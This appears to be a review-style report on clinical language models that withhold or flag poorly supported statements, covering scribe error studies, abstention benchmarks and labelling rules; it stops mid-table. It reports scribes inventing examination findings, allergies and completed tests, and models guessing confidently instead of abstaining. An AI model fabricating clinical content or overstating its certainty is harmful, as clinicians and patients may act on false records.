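# Abstention in clinical language models: withholding poorly supported statements for clinician review

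## Clinical drafts, unsupported statements and the idea of withholding them

Clinical language models write first drafts of medical documents. The best-known products are ambient scribes, which record and transcribe a conversation between a patient and a clinician, then turn it into a structured visit note. Other systems start from text already in the hospital record. Some condense the notes of a whole admission into a discharge summary, or into its brief hospital course section, a short narrative of what happened during the stay. Others take the findings section of a radiology report, which lists what the images show, and write the impression, a few lines interpreting the findings.

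In all of these uses, the model drafts and a clinician signs. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, describes a scribe's output as a summary for the clinician to review for accuracy. It also cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or billing codes rose from 21 to 28 percent between 2024 and 2026. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires staff to check a scribe's notes before adding them to the patient's record, and staff remain responsible for the record's accuracy. The MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, also relies on clinician review. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), software that only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review falls outside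 the rules for medical devices. The Royal College of Physicians objected to this exemption in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*.

Much therefore depends on a busy clinician reading the draft closely. Aali, Van Veen and colleagues (2024), in *A Dataset and Benchmark for Hospital Course Summarization*, note that clinicians short of time may read only the brief hospital course and skip the rest of the discharge summary. They also warn of automation bias, here the tendency to accept a machine's draft as final without reviewing it thoroughly.

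Some statements in these drafts have no basis in the conversation or the record. One remedy is to estimate how well the source supports each statement, then withhold or flag the least supported ones so that a clinician checks them before relying on them. Two systems apply this idea to clinical summaries. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents ClinTrace, which withholds the sentences with the least support from the source, judging by the drafting model's internal signals. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that flags doubtful sentences but leaves them in place. With either system, the text that is not withheld or flagged should be more faithful to the source, but there is less of it.

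### The terms, on an invented note

Suppose a patient telephones her doctor. She has had a dry cough for two weeks, she takes lisinopril 10 mg a day for her blood pressure, and she is allergic to penicillin. The doctor replaces the lisinopril with losartan, books a blood pressure check in two weeks and asks her to ring at once if she coughs up blood. Count those as six important facts. A model then drafts this note:

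1. Dry cough for two weeks.
2. Takes lisinopril 10 mg daily.
3. Chest clear on auscultation.
4. Lisinopril stopped, losartan started.
5. Blood pressure check in two weeks.

The transcript of the call is the *source*, the text (or sometimes the image) to which the draft must be faithful. Each line of the draft is a *statement*, the unit that a system scores. A statement is usually a sentence, but some methods split sentences into single claims, which would divide line 4 in two. A statement is *supported* if everything it asserts appears in the source or follows from it, as judged by the study's labelling rule. Line 3 is a *hallucination* because the clinician could not have listened to the patient's chest over the telephone. The penicillin allergy and the warning about blood are *omissions*, important source content that the draft lacks.

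Whether a statement is supported is separate from whether it is true. Line 3 is a hallucination even though the patient's chest may well be clear, because nothing in the call establishes that. Line 2 is supported, but it is wrong if she misremembered her dose.

*Faithfulness* is the share of retained statements that are supported. When the system retains all five lines, it is four out of five, or 80%. If the system withholds lines 3 and 5, faithfulness rises to 100%, but *coverage*, the share of generated statements that the system retains, drops to 60%. *Completeness*, which is how much of the important source content the draft contains, also drops, from four of the six facts to three, because the system withheld a correct line along with the false one.

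*Precision* and *recall* measure how well the system chose which statements to withhold. Precision is the share of withheld statements that are hallucinations, here one of two. Recall is the share of all hallucinations that the system withheld, here one of one. A system can reach perfect recall by withholding everything, so neither number means much alone.

The literature uses "coverage" in two unrelated senses. Yan and colleagues use it for the fraction of the generated output that remains after withholding, while Bedi and colleagues use it for the representation of source sentences in the summary. In this report, "coverage" has only the first meaning, and "completeness" refers to the second. A draft with nothing withheld therefore has 100% coverage even if it leaves out half of the consultation.

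### How often drafts go wrong

In the most detailed recent count, *One note in three* (August 2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. Fifty-seven consultations were recordings of UK primary care with real clinicians and actors as patients, 45 were US clinic visits, and the team wrote the other 40. One AI model searched every note for errors in twelve separate passes. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of the 5,898 candidate errors that looked important, and a third settled their disagreements. The 618 findings that survived were in 177 notes, 31.3% of the total (95% confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6). A physician on the team, judging a blind sample, upheld 20 of 21 findings, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12 others. The rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewing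 models' instructions are.

None of the products had access to a patient record, which made the test harder than many real deployments, where a connected record would supply the patient's name and sex. When Fox and colleagues exclude invented identities and dates, the figure is still 24.8% of notes (20.8 to 29.0). This correction is rough because it assumes that a record would have prevented every error of those two kinds and none of any other kind.

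The largest groups of errors were these. The counts include repeats, since different passes often found the same error.

| Type of error | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy status and medication lists | 111 | 33 | The patient's answer about allergies is inaudible; the note records an aspirin allergy |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | An inaudible name becomes "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
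| Working diagnosis left out (one product only) | 53 | 22 | The doctor suggests gastroenteritis; the note has the advice and no diagnosis |
| Vague timing turned into calendar dates | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" becomes a specific date |
| Patient's history written up as a physical examination | 42 | 10 | A telephone consultation yields examination findings |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A heart tracing still to be arranged appears as performed that day |

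The telephone examinations are an especially clear case of unsupported statements, because the transcript alone is enough to identify them. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still included a physical-examination section describing the rash. Two of the three products made errors of this kind, which are serious because later readers assume a clinician observed the examination findings.

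Of the 618 verified failures, 33.5% are content that is present but wrong, 29.3% are added content, and 23.1% are omissions, which leave no sentence for a system to withhold.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had 50 doctors compare 450 generated notes with their transcripts, sentence by sentence. The doctors labelled 191 of 12,999 note sentences as hallucinated (1.47%) and 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences as wrongly left out (3.45%). They rated 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. Only 16.7% of the omissions were major, but there were so many more omissions that major ones still outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84.

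The 1.47% and 31.3% figures differ mostly because the first is a share of sentences and the second is a share of notes. The notes in the 2025 study averaged about 29 sentences. If 1.47% of sentences contained hallucinations, distributed at random, around 35% of such notes would contain at least one. A low sentence-level rate can therefore mean an error in about a third of notes, although errors probably cluster in practice, which would make the true share lower. The 2026 figure also includes omissions and excludes anything the reviewing models could defensibly refute, while Asgari and colleagues were testing successive versions of their own prompts on 25 consultations. The two figures therefore can't show whether scribes got better or worse between the studies.

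Other published rates vary even more. Bedi and colleagues cite an evaluation of emergency-department summaries in which 42% contained at least one hallucination and 47% an omission. Ontario's auditor general found that nine of 20 AI scribes fabricated information in simulated consultations, and 12 of 20 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed (Canadian Healthcare Technology, *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes*, 2026). The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) adds that 30% produced incomplete notes or omissions, and that the results apply to tools in use through summer 2025. The Ontario figures are shares of products that made at least one error, which is useful to a buyer but doesn't show how often a given clinician will encounter one.

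Clinicians make mistakes in notes too. Asgari and colleagues cite estimates of at least one error and four omissions in the average human-written note. However, UW Medicine describes a 2026 study in which 30 blinded raters scored human notes above AI notes in every test case. Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes for comparison, so their count cannot show whether a scribe's note is worse than the one it replaces.

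### The loop in five steps

Systems that withhold weak statements differ in almost every detail, but the basic procedure is short:

1. A language model drafts the document from the source.
2. The system gives each statement a *support score*, a number that estimates how well the source supports it.
3. The system compares each score with a *threshold*.
4. It withholds or flags the statements at or below the threshold. Withholding in the broad sense means keeping a statement out of the text presented as reliable. A flag does this by marking the statement and leaving it visible.
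5. The clinician checks those statements against the source and decides whether to keep, correct or delete them.

In the telephone example, support scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.40 and a threshold of 0.5 would flag lines 3 and 5. A threshold of 0.3 would flag only line 3, the false examination, and leave the correct line about the blood pressure check. In practice, the scores of supported and unsupported statements usually overlap, so raising the threshold catches more hallucinations but also makes clinicians check more correct statements.

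The loop is useful because it directs a clinician's attention to a short list of suspect statements, which is easier to take seriously than a full draft. At the rate Asgari and colleagues found, a clinician reads about 68 sentences for each hallucinated one, and it is hard to stay alert through that many correct sentences.

But the same rarity limits the share of withheld statements that can be hallucinations. If 1.47% of statements are hallucinations and a system withholds 20% of all statements, at most about 7% of the withheld statements can be hallucinations, however good the score is. The remaining 93% are correct, but somebody still has to check them. Withholding can catch more errors where drafts are poor. In the ClinTrace experiments, an AI judge found nearly four in ten generated sentences less than fully supported, so those drafts were very different from a well-tuned scribe's. Results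 from one setting should not be applied to the other without allowing for this difference.

The loop also cannot detect omissions, such as an allergy missing from the draft, because step 2 scores only what the model wrote.

### The reject option

The idea of a machine that declines to answer dates back to at least 1957, when C. K. Chow, an engineer working on the automatic reading of printed characters, published *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*. Chow argued that a machine could name the most probable character when that probability was high enough, and otherwise reject the character and leave it for other handling. This became known as the reject option. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) showed how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more, with a threshold that depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection.

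Machine-learning researchers later took up the same problem as *selective prediction*. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener gave it an influential formulation in 2010. They described a classifier by two quantities: its coverage, the share of inputs for which it gives an answer, and its risk, the error rate on those inputs. The clinical version carries over directly. Let a draft contain N statements, and for a threshold λ let R(λ) be the number with a support score above λ and S(λ) the number of those that are supported. Then

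coverage = R(λ) / N  and  faithfulness = S(λ) / R(λ).

Faithfulness is one minus the selective risk. Raising λ never increases coverage. It raises faithfulness only if the score tends to rank unsupported statements below supported ones, which the definitions do not guarantee.

Chow's machine accepted or rejected printed characters one at a time, and each character had a single right answer. But a clinical draft contains dozens of statements that depend on one another, so removing one can make the next misleading. Chow's rule also assumes that the probability of each answer is known, but a support score is only an estimate and often isn't a probability.

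### The datasets

Most of the experiments on ClinTrace and CARE draw on five clinical collections:

- ACI-Bench: 207 role-played doctor–patient conversations with visit notes, published by Yim, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *ACI-BENCH*.
- MIMIC-CXR: chest X-rays and their reports from 227,835 studies at a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2016, according to *Ran Score* (2026); the model writes the impression from the findings.
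- MIMIC-BHC: hospital notes from which the model writes the brief hospital course; CARE uses 500, while Aali and colleagues prepared 270,033 such pairs from the same family of records.
- CliConSummation: 1,668 online consultations with summaries, some including a patient's photograph, from Tiwari, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Experience and Evidence are the eyes of an excellent summarizer!*; ClinTrace uses 1,662.
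- Priv-DS: CARE's private set of 500 hospital admissions, averaging 24.5 notes each, from which the model writes a discharge summary.

CARE also includes SumPubMed, a set of biomedical articles and abstracts, as a test outside clinical notes.

The reference notes in ACI-Bench show how easily unsupported text gets into a record. The original notes came from marketing demonstrations and contained invented vital signs, examination findings and stock statements that the patient understood and agreed with the plan. Four annotators marked whatever had no basis in the conversation, and Yim and colleagues removed most of it. They kept some items because deleting them would have damaged the note.

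The collections also differ in how hard they are to summarise. The average source has 8 sentences in MIMIC-CXR, 52 in ACI-Bench, 115 in MIMIC-BHC and 359 in Priv-DS. Bedi and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to draft all the summaries and GPT-5 to label them. The share of hallucinated sentences was 4.4% on ACI-Bench, 6.1% on MIMIC-BHC, 6.6% on MIMIC-CXR and 8.5% on Priv-DS. Length alone does not explain the differences, because Priv-DS, with the longest sources, had the highest rate, but the short radiology reports in MIMIC-CXR had the second highest.

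## Ways a system can decline: refusing, deleting, flagging and holding for review

A system that doubts a statement can omit it, change it, flag it or withhold the whole document. These choices leave the clinician in very different positions, even when the support score and threshold are the same.

One sentence from a radiology summary shows how these options differ. The findings describe two pleural effusions, collections of fluid around the lungs. The right one has shrunk since the last image, and the left one is unchanged. The summary reads "Pleural effusions stable or decreased", which is true of each effusion but doesn't tell the reader which side improved. Suppose a checker gives this sentence a low support score.

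| Design | What the clinician sees | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines to write the line | A summary with a gap, or a remark that the model could not summarise the effusions | The comparison with the last image |
| The system rejects the whole draft | No draft | Every other line, right or wrong |
| The system deletes the sentence | A clean summary that never mentions effusions | Both findings, and any sign that they were there |
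| The system corrects it silently | "Right effusion smaller, left unchanged", if the correction works | Any hint of doubt, including when the correction swaps the sides |
| The system rewords it more vaguely | "Pleural effusions present" | The change over time |
| The system flags it | The original sentence with a warning mark | Nothing from the text, but checking takes time |
| The system holds the draft for release | The original sentence, unmarked, in a draft that nobody else can read yet | Time, for whoever is waiting |

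### Asking the model to decline

The easiest design to implement is a prompt instruction telling the model not to write anything it cannot support. This works only if models can detect when they lack grounds for an answer and then abstain. Three benchmarks from 2026 tested this on multiple-choice medical questions, where researchers can easily remove the correct option and see what the model does.

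In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answer from standard exam questions and added the option "I abstain". Their prompt presented abstaining as a safety-critical decision with consequences for a patient. The models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the answers, which left no grounds for picking any answer.

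*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on questions from Indian medical entrance exams, US licensing exams and the JAMA Clinical Challenges, a series of difficult real cases. The researchers replaced the correct answer with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance", alongside one or more wrong answers. The wording strongly affected how often models abstained. On the real cases, with three wrong answers, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. Picking one of the four options at random would give 25%. GPT-4o abstained about 30% of the time with the most favourable wording.

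Larger models were better at finding the right answer when it was there, but they generally did not improve as much at abstaining. Guo and colleagues call the gap between these two abilities the humility deficit.

They also offered "None of the Above" and "I don't know" together. The instructions told models to pick the former if they could rule out every answer and the latter if they were not certain enough to decide. Averaged over the 17 models, "I don't know" made up 5% to 9% of choices, depending on the question set, and wrong answers made up 52% to 71%. Only four models showed the expected shift away from wrong answers when "I don't know" was added. With that option available, GPT-5.2 gave more wrong answers on the real cases and fewer on the licensing questions. Both effects reversed when the prompt asked it to reason step by step first.

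Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, came closer to clinical practice by using GPT-4.1-mini to find and delete the details needed to answer each question. Each question had four versions, complete or incomplete, with or without an option to abstain. For each question, they computed the set of answers that the model could not rule out, designed to contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time, and used a larger set as a sign of greater uncertainty.

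Adding the abstain option enlarged these sets far more than deleting the clinical details did. Some of that increase is probably mechanical, since the extra option is one more candidate for the set. The result is still worrying, because the missing details should have made the model less certain. Larger models, worked examples in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

Human annotators then judged a sample of the incomplete questions and thought abstaining was medically appropriate in 77.55% of cases. When the model abstained, they agreed with it 71.43% of the time, but it abstained in only 13.16% of the cases where they thought it should. These percentages match a sample of 49 questions in which the annotators favored abstaining on 38 and the model abstained on seven, five of them appropriately. If the sample was that small, the 13% figure is imprecise, but the other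 two benchmarks make it hard to doubt that the model abstains too rarely.

The newest model in CLEAR is GPT-5.2, and stronger ones have appeared since. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a 200-case radiology test that includes some of these newer models. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Claude Fable 5 did best on the main measure, which rewards reliable and safe answers, while Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, so the most accurate model is not necessarily the best at abstaining.

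That scoring rule also suggests why models guess. A confident answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so it beats "I don't know" only when p is above one half. On an ordinary exam, a wrong answer and a blank both score zero, so guessing never lowers the score. Models tuned to do well on such exams would learn to guess. Guo and colleagues attributed guessing more to training from human feedback, which rewards answers that seem helpful, but they did not test that explanation.

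These benchmarks use exam questions, but a model writing a visit note works from a transcript and isn't given a list of options. It may be better at detecting that a transcript never mentions a chest examination than at detecting that it can't reliably answer a diagnostic question, but the benchmarks can't show whether it is.

A model's refusal to answer an exam question is obvious, but when it declines to write one line of a thirty-line note, the line is missing without explanation. Even if the model has good judgement, the clinician cannot tell whether it left the line out as a precaution or by mistake. A hospital that wants more caution also has no setting to adjust. It can only reword the prompt, and the CLEAR results show how unpredictable the effect of wording is.

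The advantage of a checking layer outside the drafting model, as in the five-step loop, is that the hospital can change the threshold without changing the model, and can count what each setting catches. The drafting model may still produce the score, as in ClinTrace, whereas CARE uses a second model. In both cases, the drafting model does not control what happens to a low-scoring sentence.

A system can also run another check after a refusal instead of sending it straight to a person. *Rethinking LLM Verification*, by Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues, proposes a two-stage check for medical hypotheses in multiple-choice form. The system consults an ontology, a structured catalogue of medical concepts and the relations between them, only when the model abstains. This limits the extra step to cases that seem to need it. But the second stage never runs when the model guesses confidently, which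 the evidence above suggests may be the more common failure.

### Requiring a quotation

Another approach lets the model decline but also makes it show its evidence. *Show Your Work* (Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 cancer trials. From each trial's title and abstract, a model had to say whether patients with localised disease, metastatic disease, both or neither could enrol. It could also answer UNCLEAR, which counted as an abstention. In one condition the model gave only the label, while in the other it also had to copy a supporting passage from the abstract, and a program checked that the passage appeared there word for word. All three models in the study, including the one that had supplied the quotation, then judged whether each quotation supported the label, without seeing the abstract.

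| Model | Coverage, label only | Coverage, quotation required | Exact quotations | Quotations judged to support the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 84.3% | 83.3% | 73.8–78.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 92.8% | 91.2% | 48.0–59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 94.5% | 91.2% | 67.2–73.5% |

Coverage here is the share of runs that produced a usable label, and the ranges in the last column come from using three different judges. The quotation requirement reduced coverage only slightly, but it did not make the labels more accurate. Accuracy did not change significantly for GPT-5.2 or Gemini, and it fell from 78.5% to 72.5% for Claude.

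The exact-match check takes little computation and rules out invented quotations, but these were uncommon. More often, the quotation was genuine but did not establish the label. For example, an abstract may mention only patients with metastatic disease when the full report shows that the trial also admitted patients with localised disease. A model can quote that abstract accurately and still choose the wrong label. Most of the models' remaining errors were of this type, with trials open to both groups labelled as metastatic only. The human annotators had the same difficulty. They initially disagreed on nine trials, and in seven of those the full text revealed a second eligible group.

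Keeping only the labels with a supportive quotation helped Claude most. Its macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each of the four classes equal weight, rose from 0.777 to between 0.856 and 0.917. For Gemini, the same filter discarded 41% to 52% of the labels, and the score barely changed, from 0.945 to between 0.932 and 0.951. A strict filter on an already accurate model can discard many correct labels for almost no gain.

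The effusion sentence would pass the exact-match check because the model could quote the finding that the right effusion has decreased, which is genuine but supports only half of the sentence. A useful gate would have to require separate evidence for each side.

### Rejecting the draft or flagging the sentence

Once a checking layer has scored every sentence, it can act on the whole draft or on single sentences. Much of the earlier work on abstention in text generation rejects whole outputs. Bedi and colleagues compared this approach with CARE's sentence flags, using a target risk of 15% for both. The target means that, on average, no more than 15% of documents should be released with a hallucination when using rejection, or contain an unflagged hallucination when using flags.

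They tried two rejection rules, one based on the lowest support score in the draft and the other on the average. All figures are means over 100 random splits of the documents, with one part used to set the threshold and the other to test it.

| Dataset | Drafts rejected, lowest score | Drafts rejected, average score | Sentences flagged by CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACI-Bench | 83.6% | 59.3% | 13.7% |
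| MIMIC-BHC | 78.8% | 56.8% | 13.5% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.1% | 28.7% | 24.4% |
| Priv-DS | 81.2% | 78.5% | 22.6% |
| SumPubMed | 28.5% | 27.5% | 7.7% |

All three methods control the risk they are meant to control, but they differ in how many hallucination-free summaries they reject. Depending on the dataset, the lowest-score rule rejected between 6% and 73% of these summaries, and the average-score rule rejected between 10% and 44%.

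The lowest-score rule rejects so many drafts because a long draft is likely to contain at least one low-scoring sentence. An ACI-Bench draft has about 27 sentences. If one sentence in 20 got a low score at random, 75% of such drafts would contain at least one. Averaging the scores avoids this but can miss a fabrication, since one fabricated sentence among 27 hardly changes the mean.

One of CARE's worked examples is a drafted 33-sentence visit note for a 58-year-old man with heart failure. CARE flags six sentences, all of them instructions or plans. GPT-5, which supplied the reference labels, labeled two of the six unsupported: an instruction to monitor blood pressure and report changes, and a statement that a nurse will go through the medications with the patient. It labeled the other four supported, including the advice to keep to a low-salt diet. The lowest-scoring sentence in the note,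 at 0.00, is about scheduling a follow-up appointment, and GPT-5 labeled it supported too. Because of that sentence, the lowest-score rule would reject the whole draft at any threshold. Flagging lets the clinician check the six sentences and work from the other 27.

The two kinds of percentage in the table are not directly comparable, and the contrast makes flagging look somewhat better than it is. A draft gets at least one flag whenever its lowest score is at or below CARE's threshold. The lowest-score rule rejects drafts by the same test, and it never needs a higher threshold than CARE to reach the same target, because its definition of failure is narrower. Under the lowest-score rule, a failure is a draft that contains a hallucination and has every sentence scoring above the threshold. Under CARE, a failure is also a draft in which something else was flagged and the hallucination was missed.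 Every draft that the lowest-score rule rejects would therefore carry at least one flag under CARE, which means that CARE would flag at least 84% of drafts on ACI-Bench. With flags, the clinician still has to check most documents, but only a few sentences in each, and has a text to edit.

A flag is probably the best design for the effusion sentence. A radiologist who sees it needs only a few seconds to check the findings and write which side has changed. Rejecting the draft would discard the whole summary over an error that takes one line to fix. But a flag only helps if someone acts on it, and how often clinicians do is a separate question from how well the system places the flags.

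### Deleting and correcting

When a system deletes a statement, the reader can't judge it. In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed a general version of this approach that splits a model's answer into claims, scores each one, and removes those below a calibrated threshold.

Companies that sell AI scribes have a reason to prefer deleting unsupported statements to flagging them, since their product is supposed to save time and a page of warnings can make it seem slower. Abridge, a US scribe company, described its version in a 2025 white paper, *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*. A model compares the claims in a draft note with the conversation, and the system removes or rewrites the unsupported ones before the draft goes to the clinician, who still reviews and signs the note.

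Deletion would be the better design if the checker were nearly always right, because a tired clinician can ignore a flag. At the thresholds CARE uses, though, most of the sentences it flags are supported. On ACI-Bench, CARE flags an average of 3.7 of the roughly 27 sentences in a draft. About 4.4% of the sentences are hallucinations, and CARE catches 87.5% of them, so about one of the 3.7 is a real hallucination. Deleting everything flagged would therefore remove between two and three supported sentences for each hallucination. In the heart failure note, it would remove the patient's low-salt diet and follow-up appointment. A company that deletes automatically would presumably set a stricter threshold and remove fewer sentences, but then more hallucinations would stay in the note unmarked.

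Silent correction keeps the content and could give the ideal result for the effusion sentence. It is harder than deletion because the system must write the true version as well as recognise that a sentence is doubtful. It usually does this with a language model that can make the same sort of mistake as the first one. If it wrongly writes that the left effusion shrank and the right one is unchanged, the new sentence is more specific than the old one, and nothing draws attention to the error.

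Yan and colleagues argue against silent correction on these grounds. They want the system to show its uncertainty and let the clinician decide. Although they describe ClinTrace as withholding sentences, the deployment they suggest would leave the doubtful ones on the page with a coloured background or a warning icon. Their experiments measure only how faithful the other sentences are, so the results would be the same whether the doubtful ones were hidden or highlighted.

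### Saying less

A system can make a statement less specific instead of keeping it unchanged or deleting it. If the recording is unclear about the dose, "takes lisinopril 10 mg daily" can become "takes lisinopril", or "takes medication for blood pressure". Each version follows from the one before, so it is at least as likely to be true.

In 2025 Zhengping Jiang, Anqi Liu and Benjamin Van Durme developed this into a method called conformal linguistic calibration. They treat a vague claim as a set of possible precise answers and widen the set until the claim reaches a chosen level of factual accuracy. Abstaining is the extreme case, in which the claim is so vague that it excludes no answer. Designers can therefore make a claim less specific by degrees instead of only keeping or deleting it. The method was designed for factual claims in general, not specifically for clinical notes.

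In medicine, the details this method would remove are often the ones a reader needs. A model can easily get a dose, a date or the side of the body wrong, and a colleague may act on that detail. "Takes medication for blood pressure" is safe to write but of little use to a pharmacist. The effusion sentence already reads like the output of such a system, because "stable or decreased" covers both possibilities without saying which is true. Making it even vaguer in response to its low score would be a mistake, since the findings contain the precise answer.

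Vaguer wording makes most sense where the source is vague. Fox and colleagues found that scribes changed "yesterday" to a specific calendar date, when keeping "yesterday" would have been more faithful to the source.

### Holding output until a clinician releases it

In the last design, the system holds back everything of a certain kind until a clinician approves it, regardless of its support score.

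Google's guardrailed AMIE, which Elahe Vedadi and colleagues presented in 2025, is the clearest example of holding output for review. It interviews patients by text to take their history but must not give them individual medical advice, such as a diagnosis or treatment plan, and a separate component checks its replies for such advice. After the conversation, the system writes a clinical note, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician reviews these in an interface called the clinician cockpit, can edit them, and decides what the patient receives. The review can take place hours after the interview.

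The team tested this in 60 simulated consultations with actors as patients. One comparison group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and another of primary care physicians, took histories under the same restriction. Guardrailed AMIE did better than both groups at taking the history, summarising the case and proposing a diagnosis and plan. The researchers caution that the clinicians were not used to working this way, so the results probably understate their ability.

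Holding every statement in a category, such as every diagnosis, avoids the main weakness of score-based designs, which let through a confident hallucination if its support score is high. But the physician has to review everything, without any indication of which statements are more doubtful. If a system held the radiology summary this way, no other doctor could act on the effusion sentence until a radiologist approved it, but the radiologist would see nothing to distinguish it from the other sentences.

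Most clinical drafting already holds text for review, since a scribe's note is not official until someone signs it. Holding and flagging are therefore easy to combine, and CARE's flags are meant for the person reviewing the draft. The hold guarantees that someone sees the draft before anyone relies on it, and the flags mark which lines to check against the source.

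## Deciding whether a statement is supported by the record

To find out whether flags fall on the right sentences, researchers need to label each sentence as supported or unsupported by the source. Every faithfulness figure depends on these labels. Clinicians can assign them, but checking every sentence against a long record is slow, so the ClinTrace and CARE experiments both use a large language model instead. Any labeller needs a rule for what counts as support, and different sensible rules can give very different counts of supported sentences for the same draft.

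### Paraphrase, inference and stock phrases

In the invented telephone consultation, the doctor replaced lisinopril with losartan. Suppose the doctor never said why, and the draft contains three more lines:

6. Non-productive cough for 14 days.
7. Cough attributed to lisinopril.
8. Patient understands and agrees with the plan.

Line 6 is a paraphrase, and almost any rule would count it as supported. Line 7 is an inference. Dry cough is a well-known side effect of lisinopril, and losartan is a common substitute, so most doctors reading the transcript would guess that a cough was the reason for the switch. Line 8 is a stock phrase that clinicians add to notes out of habit, and nothing in the call establishes it.

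Under a literal rule, lines 7 and 8 are hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues applied such a rule by having two clinicians check each note for sentences without evidence in the transcript, with a senior clinician settling disagreements. Of the 191 hallucinations, 20 concerned causes, and line 7 would probably have been counted among them. The ACI-Bench annotators treated stock phrases such as line 8 the same way.

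Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, argue that literal rules misjudge clinical notes. They studied SOAP notes, which have sections for the patient's account (subjective), the findings (objective), the assessment and the plan. Writers of these notes are supposed to turn everyday words into medical terms and infer diagnoses and plans, so a labeller who demands explicit text for everything will count ordinary clinical reasoning as hallucination. They call this "over literal evaluation bias". Fox and colleagues report that when the team relabelled reasonable inferences as supported, the flagged rate on the same notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1%. They add that the team belongs to a company that sells clinical documentation software.

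A note that only restated the conversation would be a poor one, but someone reading the signed note will take line 7 as the doctor's opinion, and the doctor may have had another reason for the switch. A lenient rule on inference is also most lenient in the parts of the note where mistakes do the most harm. In the data from Asgari and colleagues, major hallucinations were most common in the plan, followed by the assessment. If inferences had a separate label, a study could report the rate with and without them and would not have to choose between a strict and a lenient rule.

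The rule can vary even within one system. Bedi and colleagues wrote several versions of it for the smaller model that scores sentences in CARE. In the general version, a reasonable inference is only partly supported. In the version for visit notes, clinical interpretation and standard documentation conventions are fully supported, so lines 7 and 8 might both pass. The version for hospital courses treats a sentence as unsupported if it omits a turning point that changes the clinical meaning, even when everything it asserts is in the record. The radiology version accepts a sentence only if a radiologist would learn nothing from it beyond the findings, and it treats any new diagnosis as unsupported. But an impression is meant to interpret the findings, so this version penalises a drafting model for some of the interpretation an impression requires.

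### Sentences, claims and partial support

Labellers also need to know what unit to judge. Suppose the draft contained the sentence "Takes lisinopril 10 mg daily for blood pressure and has no allergies". It makes three claims, and the last is false because the patient is allergic to penicillin. A labeller judging by sentence marks the whole sentence as a hallucination, while one judging by claim marks two claims as supported and one as unsupported. If a draft has ten sentences of three claims each, and two of those sentences contain one false claim each, its faithfulness is 80% by sentence and 93% by claim.

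Checking each claim separately locates an error more exactly than checking whole sentences. But clinicians read sentences, and splitting them into claims adds a step that can go wrong. For example, the claim "the dose was doubled" cannot be interpreted without the name of the drug.

Yan and colleagues label whole sentences instead of splitting them. They had Claude Opus 4.6 judge each generated sentence as supported, partially supported or unsupported, and counted the last two as unfaithful. Of 3,369 sentences from Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, 37.8% were unfaithful, compared with 38.3% of 3,000 from HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a model tuned on medical data.

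Counting partial support as failure makes sense for a system that sends doubtful sentences to a clinician, because a sentence with the right drug and the wrong dose needs checking. But the 38% failure rate is not the rate at which these models invent things, because it can include partly supported sentences. If half of HuatuoGPT's unfaithful sentences were partly supported, counting those as faithful would raise its faithfulness from 61.7% to about 81%.

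In the CARE experiments, GPT-5 labelled each sentence supported or unsupported, then verified the labels in a second pass. The ClinTrace figures, which cover MIMIC-CXR impressions and online consultations, are nearly six times CARE's 6.6% for MIMIC-CXR. Much of the gap may come from the drafting models, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters in the ClinTrace experiments and 70 billion in CARE's. But the labelling model and the treatment of partial support also differed, and the published figures are not enough to separate these causes.

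### Comparing the labels with clinicians' judgement

Yan and colleagues checked the judge's labels on 100 randomly chosen sentences by hand. They say the agreement was consistent with earlier studies but do not give a figure. They introduce this check when explaining the labels that record each statement's source sentences, and extend it to the faithfulness labels only in their discussion of limitations. A sample of 100 would also give an imprecise estimate, since agreement on 90 sentences would have a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 94%.

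Bedi and colleagues ran a more thorough check. Two clinicians independently labelled 772 generated sentences in 46 documents from three datasets. The measure of agreement was F1, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1. For two labellers and a chosen class of sentence,

F1 = 2 × (sentences both put in the class) / (sentences one put in the class + sentences the other put in the class).

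The choice of class makes a very large difference.

| | ACI-Bench | MIMIC-BHC | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled | 465 | 228 | 79 |
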